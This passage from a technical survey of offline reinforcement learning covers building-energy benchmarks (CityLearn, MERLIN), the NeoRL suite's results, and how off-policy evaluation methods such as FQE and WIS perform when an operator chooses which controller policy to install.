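| Rule-based | 42.1% | 122.0 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| SAC, buildings only | 6.6% | 79.9 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| SAC, with grid | 2.1% | 68.2 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| PPO, buildings only | 1.1% | 78.9 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| PPO, with grid | 0.1% | 71.3 | 0.6 | 7.3 |

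The learned policies almost eliminated the voltage violations, but they let rooms get 7 °C colder than the target, which occupants wouldn't accept. Part of the improvement probably came from using less electricity, because switching off the heat pumps raises the voltage. Lower use can't be the whole explanation, since PPO with the grid reward used slightly more electricity than SAC with the same reward and still had fewer violations.

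Zhang and colleagues conclude that a penalty in the reward cannot guarantee that a policy respects the grid's limits. The same problem applies to comfort, which their reward also included.

The rule-based controller used more electricity and caused more violations than no control at all. SAC with the buildings-only reward appears to save 35 percent of the electricity when compared with the rule-based controller, but it saves 20 percent when compared with no control.

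### Version 3: requested and applied actions

The indicators in earlier versions do not show how often the simulator had to correct a policy. *CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that records the requested and applied actions separately. Suppose a policy requests 7.2 kW for an electric car from one phase of a house's connection. That phase has a limit of 7 kW and already carries 4 kW, so the simulator applies 3 kW and records a shortfall of 4.2 kW. A policy that constantly requests too much may still achieve a low electricity bill, but the log now shows how much it relies on the simulator's limits.

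Version 3 also counts services a controller fails to deliver, such as when a car leaves without enough charge or a washing cycle misses its deadline. Fonseca and colleagues compared rule-based controllers in a simulated community of 17 members over a year. Ordinary operation cost 28,700 euros and gave every car at least its minimum charge. A rule that also considered solar power, prices and peaks reduced the cost to 22,300 euros, but cars left below the minimum in about 6 percent of the 2,757 departures. A simpler rule cost 24,400 euros and always met the minimum, but raised the peak from 105 to 121 kW. Ranking by cost alone would place the rule that left some cars undercharged above the simpler one.

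A long time step can also hide problems. Fonseca and colleagues computed a peak of 281.5 kW from one artificial year of data recorded every 15 seconds. When they averaged the data over each hour, the peak fell to 96.8 kW, although the total energy was the same. The first version's hourly peak indicator would miss such a short surge, even one large enough to overload a connection.

During an episode, meter readings can now go missing or contain errors, forecasts can be wrong, commands can get lost, and equipment can stop responding. When a reading is missing, the building's real demand is unchanged, but the controller receives a marker such as −9999 instead of the measurement. A neural network trained without such markers would have to act on an input far outside its training data.

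In a one-week test with all four kinds of failure, a storage controller's grid imports rose by about 0.011 and its cost by about 0.004, both expressed as ratios to a reference controller's values. The effects were small, but the failures covered only 20 hourly steps. The published examples show that the simulator can create such failures, but they don't show how a learned policy would handle them because they test only rule-based controllers.

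### MERLIN: batteries in 17 homes

The first Challenge used simulated buildings, but a later one used a year of meter readings from 17 energy-efficient homes in Fontana, California. *MERLIN* (Nweye, Sankaranarayanan and Nagy, 2023) used the same readings to train battery controllers. Eight of the homes had batteries and only six of those were in use, so the study simulated a battery in every home. It subtracted the effect of the solar panels and any real battery from each meter reading to get the household's own demand.

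This kind of log avoids the central difficulty of offline learning. A family's recorded demand does not depend on what the battery did, so a program with a good battery model can calculate what any other charging decision would have cost. The same calculation is not possible with a heating log, because heating changes the indoor temperature. MERLIN has this advantage only while the battery model is accurate and families don't change their habits in response to the battery.

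The homes' batteries followed one of three schedules, and Nweye and colleagues used the one that best reproduced the measured battery use as the rule-based reference. It charges the batteries between 9 a.m. and noon and starts discharging them at 6 p.m. The same schedule set the actions for the first 3,671 hours of training, about five months, so that a new SAC policy would not start by acting randomly. After that, SAC chose its own actions in the simulator. The paper calls this offline training because it takes place before deployment, but SAC was not learning from a fixed log. In the full-year setup, training covered the year ten times, so the schedule set only about 4 percent of the actions.

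The reward for each hour was

$$r = -\left(1 + \operatorname{sign}(C) \times \text{charge}\right) \times |C|,$$

where $C$ is the cost of electricity from the grid and charge runs from 0 for an empty battery to 1 for a full one. Buying 50 cents' worth of power costs the policy 0.5 points with an empty battery and 1 point with a full one. When the home exports solar power, $C$ is negative, and the penalty disappears only if the battery is full. The reward therefore encourages the policy to store surplus solar power first and use it before buying more.

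Each home had its own policy. Compared with the schedule, the learned policies cut the group's ramping by more than half and its average daily peak by more than a quarter. Electricity purchases, bills and emissions fell by over 15 percent on average. The schedule was easy to beat on the group measures because it charged every battery in the same three hours, which raised the neighbourhood's peak above its level without batteries. The policies were tested on the same year of data they were trained on, so these figures don't show how well they would do in a new year.

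In a better test, the team trained the policies on August to December and ran them from January to July, while they continued to learn. Their purchases, bills and emissions were 6 to 7 percent higher, and their ramping 11 percent higher, than those of policies trained on all 12 months, which included the test period. They still generally did better than the schedule and than having no battery. However, the team had chosen the algorithm's settings and the form of the reward through trials on the full year, so the test months were not entirely new.

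Nweye and colleagues also moved each policy to the other 16 homes, where it continued to learn for a year. The neighbourhood's bills were on average 11 percent higher than with policies trained for each home, and ramping was 29 percent higher. If a home's own policy reduces its bill to 78 percent of the bill without a battery, an 11 percent increase raises it to about 87 percent, so the transferred policy keeps somewhat more than half of the saving. In most cases the transferred policy still beat the schedule, which makes it a reasonable starting point for a home with no records of its own.

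The policies had learned less about the batteries' limits than their scores suggest. In one sample week, some kept sending charge commands to a battery that was already full. In a home whose solar panels produced nothing, the policy sent discharge commands to an empty battery all week. The simulator ignored these commands, so they carried no penalty. None of these policies controlled a real battery, and only trials in real homes can show whether the equipment would ignore such commands as harmlessly.

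## NeoRL: the same methods on narrow data, from Hopper to CityLearn

NeoRL puts Hopper and CityLearn in one suite and trains the same offline methods on data from both. It also compares each learned policy with the controller that was already running, the comparison an operator would ask for first. Qin and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2021 and published a revised paper in 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The two versions differ in their sets of methods and in their numbers. Returns for single datasets below come from the preprint, and average ranks come from the 2022 paper.

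### A recipe for narrow data

For each simulator, Qin and colleagues train a SAC agent until it stops improving and save its policy at regular intervals. The saved policy with the highest return becomes the expert. Policies with about 25, 50 and 75 percent of the expert's return become the low, medium and high levels. At each level they pick four policies with similar returns. They use three to collect the training data and the fourth to collect a separate test set, a tenth as large, for checking policies before deployment.

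A SAC policy outputs a mean and a spread for every action. To collect NeoRL's data, the program executes the mean on 80 percent of steps and draws an action at random from the spread on the other 20 percent. D4RL's policies draw at random on every step. Qin and colleagues kept some noise to imitate the mistakes of human operators and to avoid recording nearly the same episode over and over, which may happen when a noiseless policy runs in a predictable simulator such as Hopper.

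The recipe needs no added noise when the simulator is already highly random. Qin and colleagues apply this exception to the industrial benchmark, which simulates equipment such as gas turbines. They also call CityLearn highly random, but they apparently added noise there, since the preprint lists different returns for its working and behaviour policies.

Datasets come in three sizes: 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories (recorded episodes), or 99, 999 and 9,999 in the preprint. The small size is the realistic one. Qin and colleagues give the example of a city power network whose records are split into weeks. This yields 52 trajectories a year, so collecting 100 would take about two years and collecting 10,000 would take about 192 years. Even the small size is large for CityLearn, where an episode in NeoRL lasts 1,000 hourly steps, so the smallest dataset holds more than 11 years of records.

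The 2022 suite has 52 tasks. Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CityLearn and the industrial benchmark contribute nine each, one for each combination of level and size. A stock-trading simulator adds six. The last task uses records of a human operator who sent discount coupons to real customers.

The level names mean different things on different tasks. On the scale from random policy to expert, Hopper's three working policies score 15, 46 and 70, while CityLearn's score 36, 63 and 95. "High" data on CityLearn therefore come from a controller that nearly matches the reference expert. A random policy on CityLearn earns a third of the expert's return, so a policy that earned 25 percent of that return would be worse than random.

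In the preprint, NeoRL's Hopper also adds the robot's forward position to the standard 11 observed numbers, which makes the reward easier to calculate from the records. A policy that stays up longer than the recorded robots will reach positions that appear nowhere in the data, which adds a distribution shift unrelated to hopping.

### Beating the data and losing to the controller

The table gives the preprint's results for two small datasets of 99 trajectories, one of high-quality Hopper data and one of medium-quality CityLearn data. PLAS, a method related to BCQ, trains one network to generate actions like the recorded ones and then learns which of the generated actions to choose.

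| Policy | Hopper return | Hopper score | CityLearn return | CityLearn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,294 | 100 | 50,350 | 100 |
| Working policy | 2,294 | 69.6 | 37,800 | 63.2 |
| Behaviour policy | 1,551 | 47.0 | 36,900 | 60.5 |
| Random | 5 | 0 | 16,280 | 0 |
| PLAS | 2,711 | 82.3 | 40,957 | 72.4 |
| CQL | 2,207 | 67.0 | 39,551 | 68.3 |
| BCQ | 2,072 | 62.8 | 31,398 | 44.4 |
| BC | 1,325 | 40.1 | 27,422 | 32.7 |
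| MOPO | 129 | 3.8 | 21,553 | 15.5 |

On Hopper, CQL scores 20 points more than the data it learned from, but an operator who replaced the working policy with it would lose 87 points of return per episode. Random draws on a fifth of the steps in the data had reduced the working policy's return by 743 points, nearly a third, probably because a single bad action can topple the robot and end the episode. CQL recovered most of that loss but did not improve on the working policy.

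Behaviour cloning (BC), which copies the actions in the data and ignores rewards, can produce the same apparent gain. With 999 trajectories of the same quality, BC returned 2,354, which is 24 points above the data on the normalised scale. It had averaged out the noise and roughly recovered the working policy. This would count as learning in a benchmark that compares methods only with the average return of noisy data.

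CQL lost by under 3 points, so another seed might reverse the result, and CQL beat the working policy on the other eight Hopper datasets in the preprint. The example shows that a 20-point gain over the data is no evidence of an improvement on the controller, not that CQL makes controllers worse. Other methods are affected too. Besides BC, Qin and colleagues trained six offline methods on high-quality Hopper data of each size, which gives 18 results. Twelve of these beat the data, and four of the twelve lost to the working policy.

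On CityLearn the choice of baseline matters much less. Noise lowers the medium working policy's score by less than 3 points, since a badly timed storage command cannot end the episode and the backup controller still meets the buildings' demand. CQL and PLAS beat both baselines, while BCQ, BC and MOPO lose to both. On the low-quality data, the noisy policy did slightly better than the noiseless one, returning 29,514 against 28,500. BC, trained on 99 trajectories, returned 29,420 there, which beat the working policy but fell just short of the data. This is the reverse of CQL's result on Hopper, so an operator should know the returns of both the working policy and the data.

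The working policies are a simplification, because they are partly trained neural networks, whereas a real building or plant is more likely to run rules that engineers have adjusted for years. CityLearn comes with a rule-based controller for comparison, but NeoRL does not use it as a baseline. On the industrial benchmark and in stock trading, the low-level working policies also get lower returns than random actions, so a method can beat them and still be useless.

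### Results when the simulator chooses the policy

In the 2022 paper, Qin and colleagues first choose policies by running each one for 1,000 episodes, which on CityLearn amounts to 114 years of operation per policy. They report the settings with the best average over three seeds and treat the results as an upper limit on each method's performance. CQL has a clear lead in these results, but it disappears when they choose policies from recorded data alone.

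The table gives the average rank of each policy among the ten compared, where 1 is best. BREMEN is another model-based method.

| Policy | Average rank over 52 tasks |
|---|---|
| CQL | 2.19 |
| CRR | 4.00 |
| Working policy | 4.88 |
| BC | 5.04 |
| PLAS | 5.23 |
| BREMEN | 5.31 |
| Behaviour policy | 5.67 |
| BCQ | 6.08 |
| MOPO | 7.69 |
| Random | 8.90 |

Qin and colleagues use a statistical test in which two average ranks differ significantly if they are at least 1.88 apart. CQL is significantly better than both baselines, BC and the working policy, and MOPO is significantly worse than both. The other four offline methods don't differ significantly from either baseline. The test assumes that the 52 tasks are independent, but most of them come in groups of nine that share a simulator, so these conclusions are somewhat less certain than they look.

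Counting wins gives a similar result. The six learning methods other than BC failed to beat it in 152 of 312 comparisons. The preprint, which has 51 tasks and a partly different set of methods, reports 153 failures in 306 comparisons. Much of the success came from CQL, which beat BC on 84 percent of the tasks in the preprint, while the other five methods together beat BC in only about 42 percent of their comparisons.

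The preprint's search also covered more distinct combinations of settings for CQL than for some of its rivals, with about 20 for CQL, 5 for PLAS and 4 for BCQ. This can't fully explain CQL's lead, because MOPO had 16 combinations and ranked below everything except random actions.

### Does narrow data shrink the gains?

Qin and colleagues compared medium-quality datasets from D4RL and NeoRL to find out what difference NeoRL's way of building datasets makes. The table gives each method's gain over the average return of its data, in normalised points, first for D4RL and then for NeoRL.

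| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.3, 8.6 | 54.6, 22.5 | 63.7, 14.3 |
| BCQ | 6.6, 4.6 | 22.5, 5.7 | 42.3, 18.7 |
| PLAS | 8.1, 4.8 | 4.9, 19.2 | 56.1, −8.4 |
| MOPO | 6.1, 16.3 | −5.5, −41.0 | 3.2, −3.1 |

The gain is smaller on NeoRL in ten of the twelve cases. Qin and colleagues conclude that exploratory data make offline methods look better than they would be on a real system's logs.

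The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is less certain. The D4RL figures come from other researchers' papers, while the NeoRL figures come from Qin and colleagues' own runs. CQL's gain of 54.6 on Hopper seems to rest on an unusually high published score of about 86.6, since the other methods' results imply that the data averages 32. When Qin and colleagues ran their own version of CQL on the D4RL data for the preprint, its return was 2,528, equivalent to a score of 78 and a gain of 46, which is still twice the gain on NeoRL.

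The amount of data also matters, and narrow data can be a much more serious handicap on one robot than on another. In the preprint, CQL's gain on NeoRL's medium Hopper data was 23 points with 99 trajectories, 41 with 999 and 48 with 9,999. With the most data, CQL did about as well on Hopper as it did with D4RL's data. On Walker2d, its gain rose only from 8 to 19 points, far below the 63.7 on D4RL.

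Across the suite, more data of the same kind brought diminishing returns. In the 2022 paper, five of the seven learning methods improved on average when the data grew from 100 to 1,000 trajectories, but only BCQ, CQL and CRR improved again at 10,000. BREMEN improved a great deal with the first increase and then got worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that additional records from a narrow policy mostly repeat what the earlier ones contained. For example, CQL trained on low-quality Hopper data scored 527, 551 and 519 at the three sizes, so it did not improve even with a hundred times as much data.

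### The order on Hopper and the order on CityLearn

The preprint shows whether a method that does well on Hopper also does well on CityLearn. The next table gives normalised scores averaged over four datasets from each simulator, the low and medium levels, each with 99 and with 999 trajectories. MB-PPO, which appears only in the preprint, trains a policy with PPO inside a learned model. One variant starts from a BC policy and is penalised for moving away from it.

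| Policy | Hopper | CityLearn |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 45.4 | 58.3 |
| MB-PPO with penalty | 43.1 | 33.7 |
| PLAS | 37.2 | 66.5 |
| BCQ | 34.2 | 33.2 |
| BC | 32.5 | 44.9 |
| Working policy | 30.8 | 49.5 |
| Behaviour policy | 28.9 | 49.7 |
| MB-PPO without penalty | 10.7 | 20.2 |
| MOPO | 9.1 | 16.1 |

The methods rank fairly similarly on the two simulators. Of the 21 pairs that the seven learning methods form, 17 appear in the same order on both, and the two worst methods are the same. But an operator cares more about whether a method beats the working policy, and that can change between simulators. MB-PPO with the penalty beats the working policy by 12 points on Hopper and loses to it by 16 on CityLearn. BCQ goes from a small gain on Hopper to a 16-point loss on CityLearn. Choosing either method for its Hopper results would have made the buildings' control worse.

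Only CQL and PLAS beat the working policy in both columns. PLAS leads on CityLearn because of one dataset, the medium data with 999 trajectories, where it returned 54,742 and scored 112.9, well above the expert. Without that dataset, CQL would be slightly ahead. The PLAS score also shows that the CityLearn expert is far from the best possible controller, so the "high" working policy has more room for improvement than its score of 95 implies.

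The methods that rely most on a learned model did badly on CityLearn. MB-PPO without the penalty scored almost the same on all four datasets, between 19.8 and 20.7, regardless of their quality or size. It may have learned to push its storage commands to their limits, where the backup controller takes over and the policy hardly affects the outcome, but this is a guess because the preprint does not report the actions. The 2022 paper notes that MOPO and BREMEN also do poorly on the industrial benchmark, and suggests that an ordinary prediction-error measure is not enough to learn a good model there.

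In both versions of the paper, the model-based method MOPO was far ahead of the model-free methods on low and medium HalfCheetah data, and Qin and colleagues still think model-based methods may have better prospects on real systems. The Hopper and CityLearn results are evidence against model-based methods, and a suite without CityLearn would omit part of that evidence.

### What later papers keep

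CityLearn is still available in NeoRL. Polixir, a company where several of NeoRL's authors work, maintains the suite's code repository, which lists CityLearn alongside the industrial benchmark and the robots. Recent papers that introduce new methods do not always use CityLearn.

In *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) test a method called ROMI on nine NeoRL datasets, all from the three walking robots. Citing two earlier papers, they note that other work on model-based methods often uses NeoRL. ROMI makes its model pessimistic by training it to predict next states about as bad as the worst ones close to those in the records. They compare it with RAMBO and MOBILE, two other pessimistic model-based methods.

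Their results are a useful test of how narrow data affects offline RL methods, because they include scores for the same methods on both D4RL and NeoRL. The table shows only the Hopper results. The NeoRL datasets have 1,000 trajectories. The last row comes from the 2021 preprint.

| Method | D4RL medium | NeoRL low | NeoRL medium | NeoRL high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 53.0 | 16.8 | 58.1 | 65.6 |
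| IQL | 66.2 | 14.3 | 56.8 | 62.4 |
| MOPO | 72.2 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| MOBILE | 77.6 | 18.1 | 47.3 | 65.0 |
| RAMBO | 95.2 | 15.1 | 37.5 | 48.7 |
| ROMI | 105.0 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 65.9 |
| Working policy | Not given | 15.3 | 46.4 | 69.6 |

All four model-based methods beat CQL and IQL on D4RL's medium data but lose to both on NeoRL's, although both datasets average just over 40 points. ROMI scores 52 points higher than CQL on the D4RL data and 11.5 points lower on the NeoRL data. Over all the walking robots, its lead over CQL shrinks from about 20 points per dataset on D4RL to less than 1 on NeoRL. One likely cause is NeoRL's narrow data. Another is that researchers have developed and tuned model-based methods on D4RL for years.

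Qiao and colleagues do not include the working policy in their published comparisons. Compared with the preprint's score for that policy, ROMI is 7 points better on the low data and about equal on the medium data. On the high data, ROMI scores best of all the methods but still below the working policy, so an operator would have no reason to install it. These comparisons are approximate because the preprint's data and the later release may differ slightly.

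These scores are no higher than those in the 2021 preprint. There, CQL scored 84 on medium Hopper data with 999 trajectories and 87 on high data, compared with 58 and 66 in the newer table. The preprint reports the score of the best policy, chosen by running the candidates, while the newer table reports averages over five seeds, so the same method's score on nearly the same data can differ by more than 20 points between papers.

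Scores on the low-quality Hopper data did not increase either. The best score in the newer table is ROMI's 22.4, but in the preprint, with 999 trajectories, MOPO scored 30.8 and MB-PPO with the penalty scored 31.9. Both are close to the 30 a robot earns by standing still, so these scores may not come from hopping either.

Two other model-based methods do well on NeoRL, according to the papers that introduced them. In *VIPO*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) train a model so that the values it implies agree with values estimated directly from the data. They claim the best results on almost all tasks in D4RL and NeoRL. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) introduce NEUBAY in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* and report that it performs about as well as the leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets from the two benchmarks.

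NEUBAY avoids the pessimism that most offline methods share. It trains a policy with memory across many learned models, any of which might be correct, and the policy must find out after deployment which one fits. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines, where the data cover only one, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never tries the other machine, whereas theirs tries it briefly and stays if it pays better. They report that the method does best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, where copying the old controller is least attractive. But the policy has to try unrecorded actions on the running system, and NeoRL's data are narrow because operators avoid doing that.

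*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) and *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) test their methods on D4RL and the successor suite, NeoRL-2, rather than the original NeoRL. *Quantile Q-Learning* uses two of the NeoRL-2 tasks. A few papers can't establish how the whole field uses the original suite, but ROMI's example shows that a result on "NeoRL" may cover only simulated walking.

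CityLearn is also used outside NeoRL. *Vintix II* (2026), which trains one model on tasks from many fields, reports results on 16 CityLearn tasks. The model matches the expert on the 12 tasks in its training set, and on the 4 it had not seen, it covers 80 percent of the distance from the random policy's score to the expert's. These scores can't be compared with NeoRL's. The returns are negative, from about −2,400 for the worst random policy to −226 for the best expert, so the reward is different, and there is no working policy to serve as a baseline.

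## Choosing a policy without running it

An operator who trains several methods, each with several settings and seeds, ends up with dozens of policies but can install only one. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) points out that most papers on offline learning avoid this problem by reporting results for the best settings. Offline policy selection replaces the simulator runs behind those results with estimates from recorded data. The usual approach is to apply off-policy evaluation (OPE) to every candidate and install the one with the highest estimated return.

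The critic from training provides an estimate of each policy's return, but this estimate is usually too high because training pushed the policy towards the actions with the highest critic estimates. The two standard alternatives compute a new estimate from the recorded data.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a new Q-network for a single policy $\pi$, which stays fixed. For each recorded transition it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

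$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

The target is the same as in Q-learning, except that it uses the value of the policy's own next action instead of the maximum over actions. After training, the estimated return is the average of $Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))$ over the recorded starting states $s_0$.

In the heating example, the logged action is low heat in the evening, with a reward of 1, then low heat at night, with a reward of 5. If all values start at zero and the candidate policy chooses low both times, the first round of updates sets the night's value to 5 and the evening's to $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$. Each round carries later rewards one step further back, so the second round uses the new night value and raises the evening's to $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, which is correct.

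A second candidate chooses low heat in the evening and high heat at night. If the network again extrapolates a value of 9 for high heat at night, FQE gives this candidate 9.1 instead of 2.8 and ranks it above the better policy. FQE takes no maximum, so it does not favor overestimated actions, but the method that trained the candidate may have. If the candidate chooses high heat because an earlier network overestimated its value, a second network fitted to similar records may well repeat the mistake.

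### Weighted importance sampling

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) needs no Q-network. It reweights the recorded episodes by how likely the new policy was to act the same way. If $\mu$ is the behaviour policy and $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$, the weight and the estimate are

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

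Suppose the behaviour policy chooses low heat with probability 0.8 and high heat with probability 0.2, while the candidate chooses low with probability 0.1 and high with probability 0.9. Each recorded high-heat choice multiplies an episode's weight by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$, and each recorded low-heat choice multiplies it by $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$. The log holds three episodes of three hours each.

| Recorded settings | Return | Weight | Share of total weight |
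|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low, low | 12 | 0.002 | 0.1% |
| Low, high, low | 10 | 0.070 | 2.7% |
| High, high, low | 6 | 2.531 | 97.2% |

The estimate is 6.1, almost exactly the return of the third episode. If that night had been mild and the same settings had returned 14, the estimate would have been 13.9. The candidate's evaluation therefore depends largely on the weather during one of the three logged episodes. A common measure of the useful sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, is 1.06 episodes here.

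Longer episodes make this worse, because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If the ratios in one 1,000-step Hopper episode are on average 1 percent higher than in another, its weight is about 21,000 times as large. WIS also can't estimate a policy's value as higher than the best recorded return, since the estimate is a weighted average of recorded returns.

Many learned policies are deterministic, and the chance that one picks exactly the recorded torque is zero. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) handles this by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to such policies. A recorded torque 0.05 away from the policy's own then gets about 1/270,000 of the weight of an exact match. The paper also uses behavioural cloning to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities, because logs rarely include them.

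### NeoRL's test of both estimators

Qin and colleagues tested FQE and WIS on all 52 NeoRL tasks. For each learning method, the candidates were policies trained with different settings and seeds. The researchers used each estimator to evaluate the candidates on NeoRL's separate test data, then measured the chosen policy's actual return in the simulator. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best.

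| Policy | FQE makes the choice | WIS makes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Working policy | 3.33 | 3.69 |
| BC | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| Behaviour policy | 3.92 | 4.42 |
| CQL | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| CRR | 4.56 | 4.42 |
| BCQ | 6.10 | 5.85 |
| BREMEN | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| PLAS | 6.56 | 5.56 |
| MOPO | 8.13 | 7.88 |
| Random | 8.48 | 8.56 |

CQL's rank was 2.19 when policies were selected using the simulator. Its good policies were still among the candidates, but neither estimator reliably identified them. The working policy needs no selection, so its rank improved only because the learned policies did worse. BC probably lost little because its candidates all copy the same data and resemble each other, so a poor choice makes little difference.

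By the paper's threshold of 1.88 ranks, four of the six offline methods are significantly worse than BC under FQE. The other two, CQL and CRR, are not significantly worse under either estimator. An operator who followed this procedure would therefore have had no good reason to prefer any of the six to BC or to the controller already in use.

In the 2021 preprint, Qin and colleagues looked more closely at FQE on the nine Walker2d datasets. They saved policies from every method throughout training, which gave hundreds of candidates per dataset, and evaluated those from the second half of training. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimated and actual orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Returns in the table are scaled so that the worst candidate's is 0 and the best candidate's is 100.

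| Dataset | Rank correlation | Top choice | Best of top five | Average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 99 | −0.28 | 18.2 | 38.4 | 33.5 |
| Low, 999 | 0.12 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 39.0 |
| Low, 9,999 | 0.34 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 42.7 |
| Medium, 99 | −0.15 | 26.4 | 88.7 | 47.3 |
| Medium, 999 | −0.13 | 0.6 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Medium, 9,999 | 0.10 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 45.9 |
| High, 99 | −0.12 | 27.4 | 73.4 | 48.1 |
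| High, 999 | −0.22 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 38.8 |
| High, 9,999 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 31.5 | 44.8 |

The rank correlation averages −0.005, so FQE's ranking was on the whole unrelated to the true one. Its top choice did worse than the average candidate on all nine datasets, with a mean score of 9.1 compared with the 43.0 expected from a random pick. Even running FQE's top five and keeping the best would have given a worse result than the average candidate on six of the nine.

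This consistent failure suggests that FQE systematically overestimated some very bad policies. The candidates included policies from the model-based method MB-PPO without its penalty. On four of the nine datasets, the best of these returned at most 303, compared with the expert's 5,143. The preprint does not identify the policies that FQE chose, but they may well have been ones that exploit one network's errors.

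### Two more favourable experiments

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. On each of ten simulated tasks, including some in which a humanoid moves using only camera images, they trained 64 policies with BC, 128 with CRR and 64 with D4PG, an actor-critic method with no mechanism for keeping its policies close to the data. They ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual value.

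The critics from training overestimated nearly every policy. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies appeared to be the best but were the worst. Re-evaluating the policies with FQE reduced the overestimation considerably. The rank correlation with the true order was above 0.9 on most tasks among BC policies and among CRR policies. It stayed low on the humanoid tasks for D4PG and for all three methods together.

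Paine and colleagues also calculated regret@5, the difference in performance between the best candidate and the best of the five with the highest estimates. For BC and CRR, it was often close to zero. They recommend training with a method such as CRR that stays close to the data, ranking the policies by FQE, and running the top few on the real system.

The Deep Off-Policy Evaluation (DOPE) benchmark, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2021, shows how much such results depend on the conditions. One half of DOPE uses data from RL Unplugged, recorded while online agents were learning, and its candidate policies were trained offline on the same data. The other half uses D4RL's datasets, and its candidates mostly come from agents trained online. For Hopper, these are 11 snapshots of a SAC agent, ranging from random to expert. The rank correlation was 0.69 on the first half and 0.25 on the second.

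No estimator was consistently best. On the D4RL half, a version of fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) had the smallest errors and made the best choices when selecting a single policy, but importance sampling ranked the candidates more accurately. FQE severely overestimated poor policies on the RL Unplugged tasks where it did badly, which would also explain the Walker2d results.

### Why the experiments disagree

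The candidate policies differ in how far their actions depart from the recorded data. Paine and colleagues trained three quarters of their policies with BC or CRR, so FQE mostly had to evaluate actions similar to recorded ones. NeoRL's candidates also came from model-based methods that fail badly on some tasks. Qin and colleagues found that when many candidates are very poor, both estimators may rate a very poor policy either high or low.

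Fu and colleagues add that, in their experience, every estimator works better when the behaviour policy is a noisy version of the policy under evaluation. In NeoRL, the working policy meets this condition, and its BC copy roughly does. The estimates are therefore most trustworthy for the policies that differ least from the behaviour policy, which also have the least potential to improve on it.

The estimators' performance also depends on the data. RL Unplugged contains alternatives to most actions, while NeoRL's narrow datasets contain few. DOPE gives the clearest evidence of this dependence because it evaluates the same 11 policies for each walking robot on five datasets. Performance varied significantly across the datasets, and no estimator was reliable on all five.

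Rank correlation and regret@5 can also look good when the top-ranked policy is bad. Suppose an estimator orders 100 policies perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. The rank correlation is still 0.94, and regret@5 is zero because the best policy is still in the top five. An operator who installs only the top choice gets the worst policy. Something similar happened on the low-quality Walker2d data with 9,999 trajectories, where the rank correlation was the highest of the nine datasets but the top choice scored 0.9.

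FQE is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist policies when the candidates stay close to varied data and the operator can test several of them. The NeoRL results are a reason not to rely on it when the log is narrow, the candidates come from many methods, and there is only one installation.

Even a perfect ranking of candidate policies doesn't show whether to install one, because the best may still be worse than the controller in use. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that deployment may require an absolute measure of a policy's quality, to judge its cost and danger. An estimator that overrates every candidate by 30 points ranks them correctly but could lead an operator to replace a good thermostat with a worse controller.

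### Tuning the evaluator

FQE has settings of its own, such as network size and learning rate, and the operator has no simulator for tuning them. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation. They propose a selection method without such settings, which worked on discrete-action tasks such as Atari games. On continuous-action tasks, poor critics reduced its performance, so they combined it with OPE.

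A simpler option is a rule of thumb. *RAMBO-RL* (2022), which introduced RAMBO, picks the settings with the lowest sum of the average estimated value and its variance late in training, because a high value is often a sign of overestimation. Tuning by running the policies still gave better results.

Checking FQE's networks on held-out records is difficult because their targets depend on their own estimates. Suppose an evening with no reward is followed, with equal chance, by a mild night, which brings a reward of 10, or a cold night, which brings 0. Without discounting, the correct values are 5 for the evening, 10 for the mild night and 0 for the cold one. A network with these values has no error on the nights, but its evening value always differs by 5 from the value of the night that follows, a squared error of 25. A second network also values the evening at 5 but values the nights at 7.5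 and 2.5. Its squared errors are 6.25 for the evening and 6.25 for the night, or 12.5 in total. This is half the correct network's error, although two of the second network's three values are wrong.

*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, October 2026) presents a method that corrects this fault. It multiplies each network's unsquared error by the difference between its value and a rival's, then averages the products so that errors due to chance cancel out. In the example, the wrong network's errors on the two nights are −2.5 and +2.5, and its values differ from the correct network's by the same amounts. The products average 6.25, while the correct network gets 0. With more candidates, the method compares each network with all the others, subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the difference, and keeps the network with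 the lowest worst-case result.

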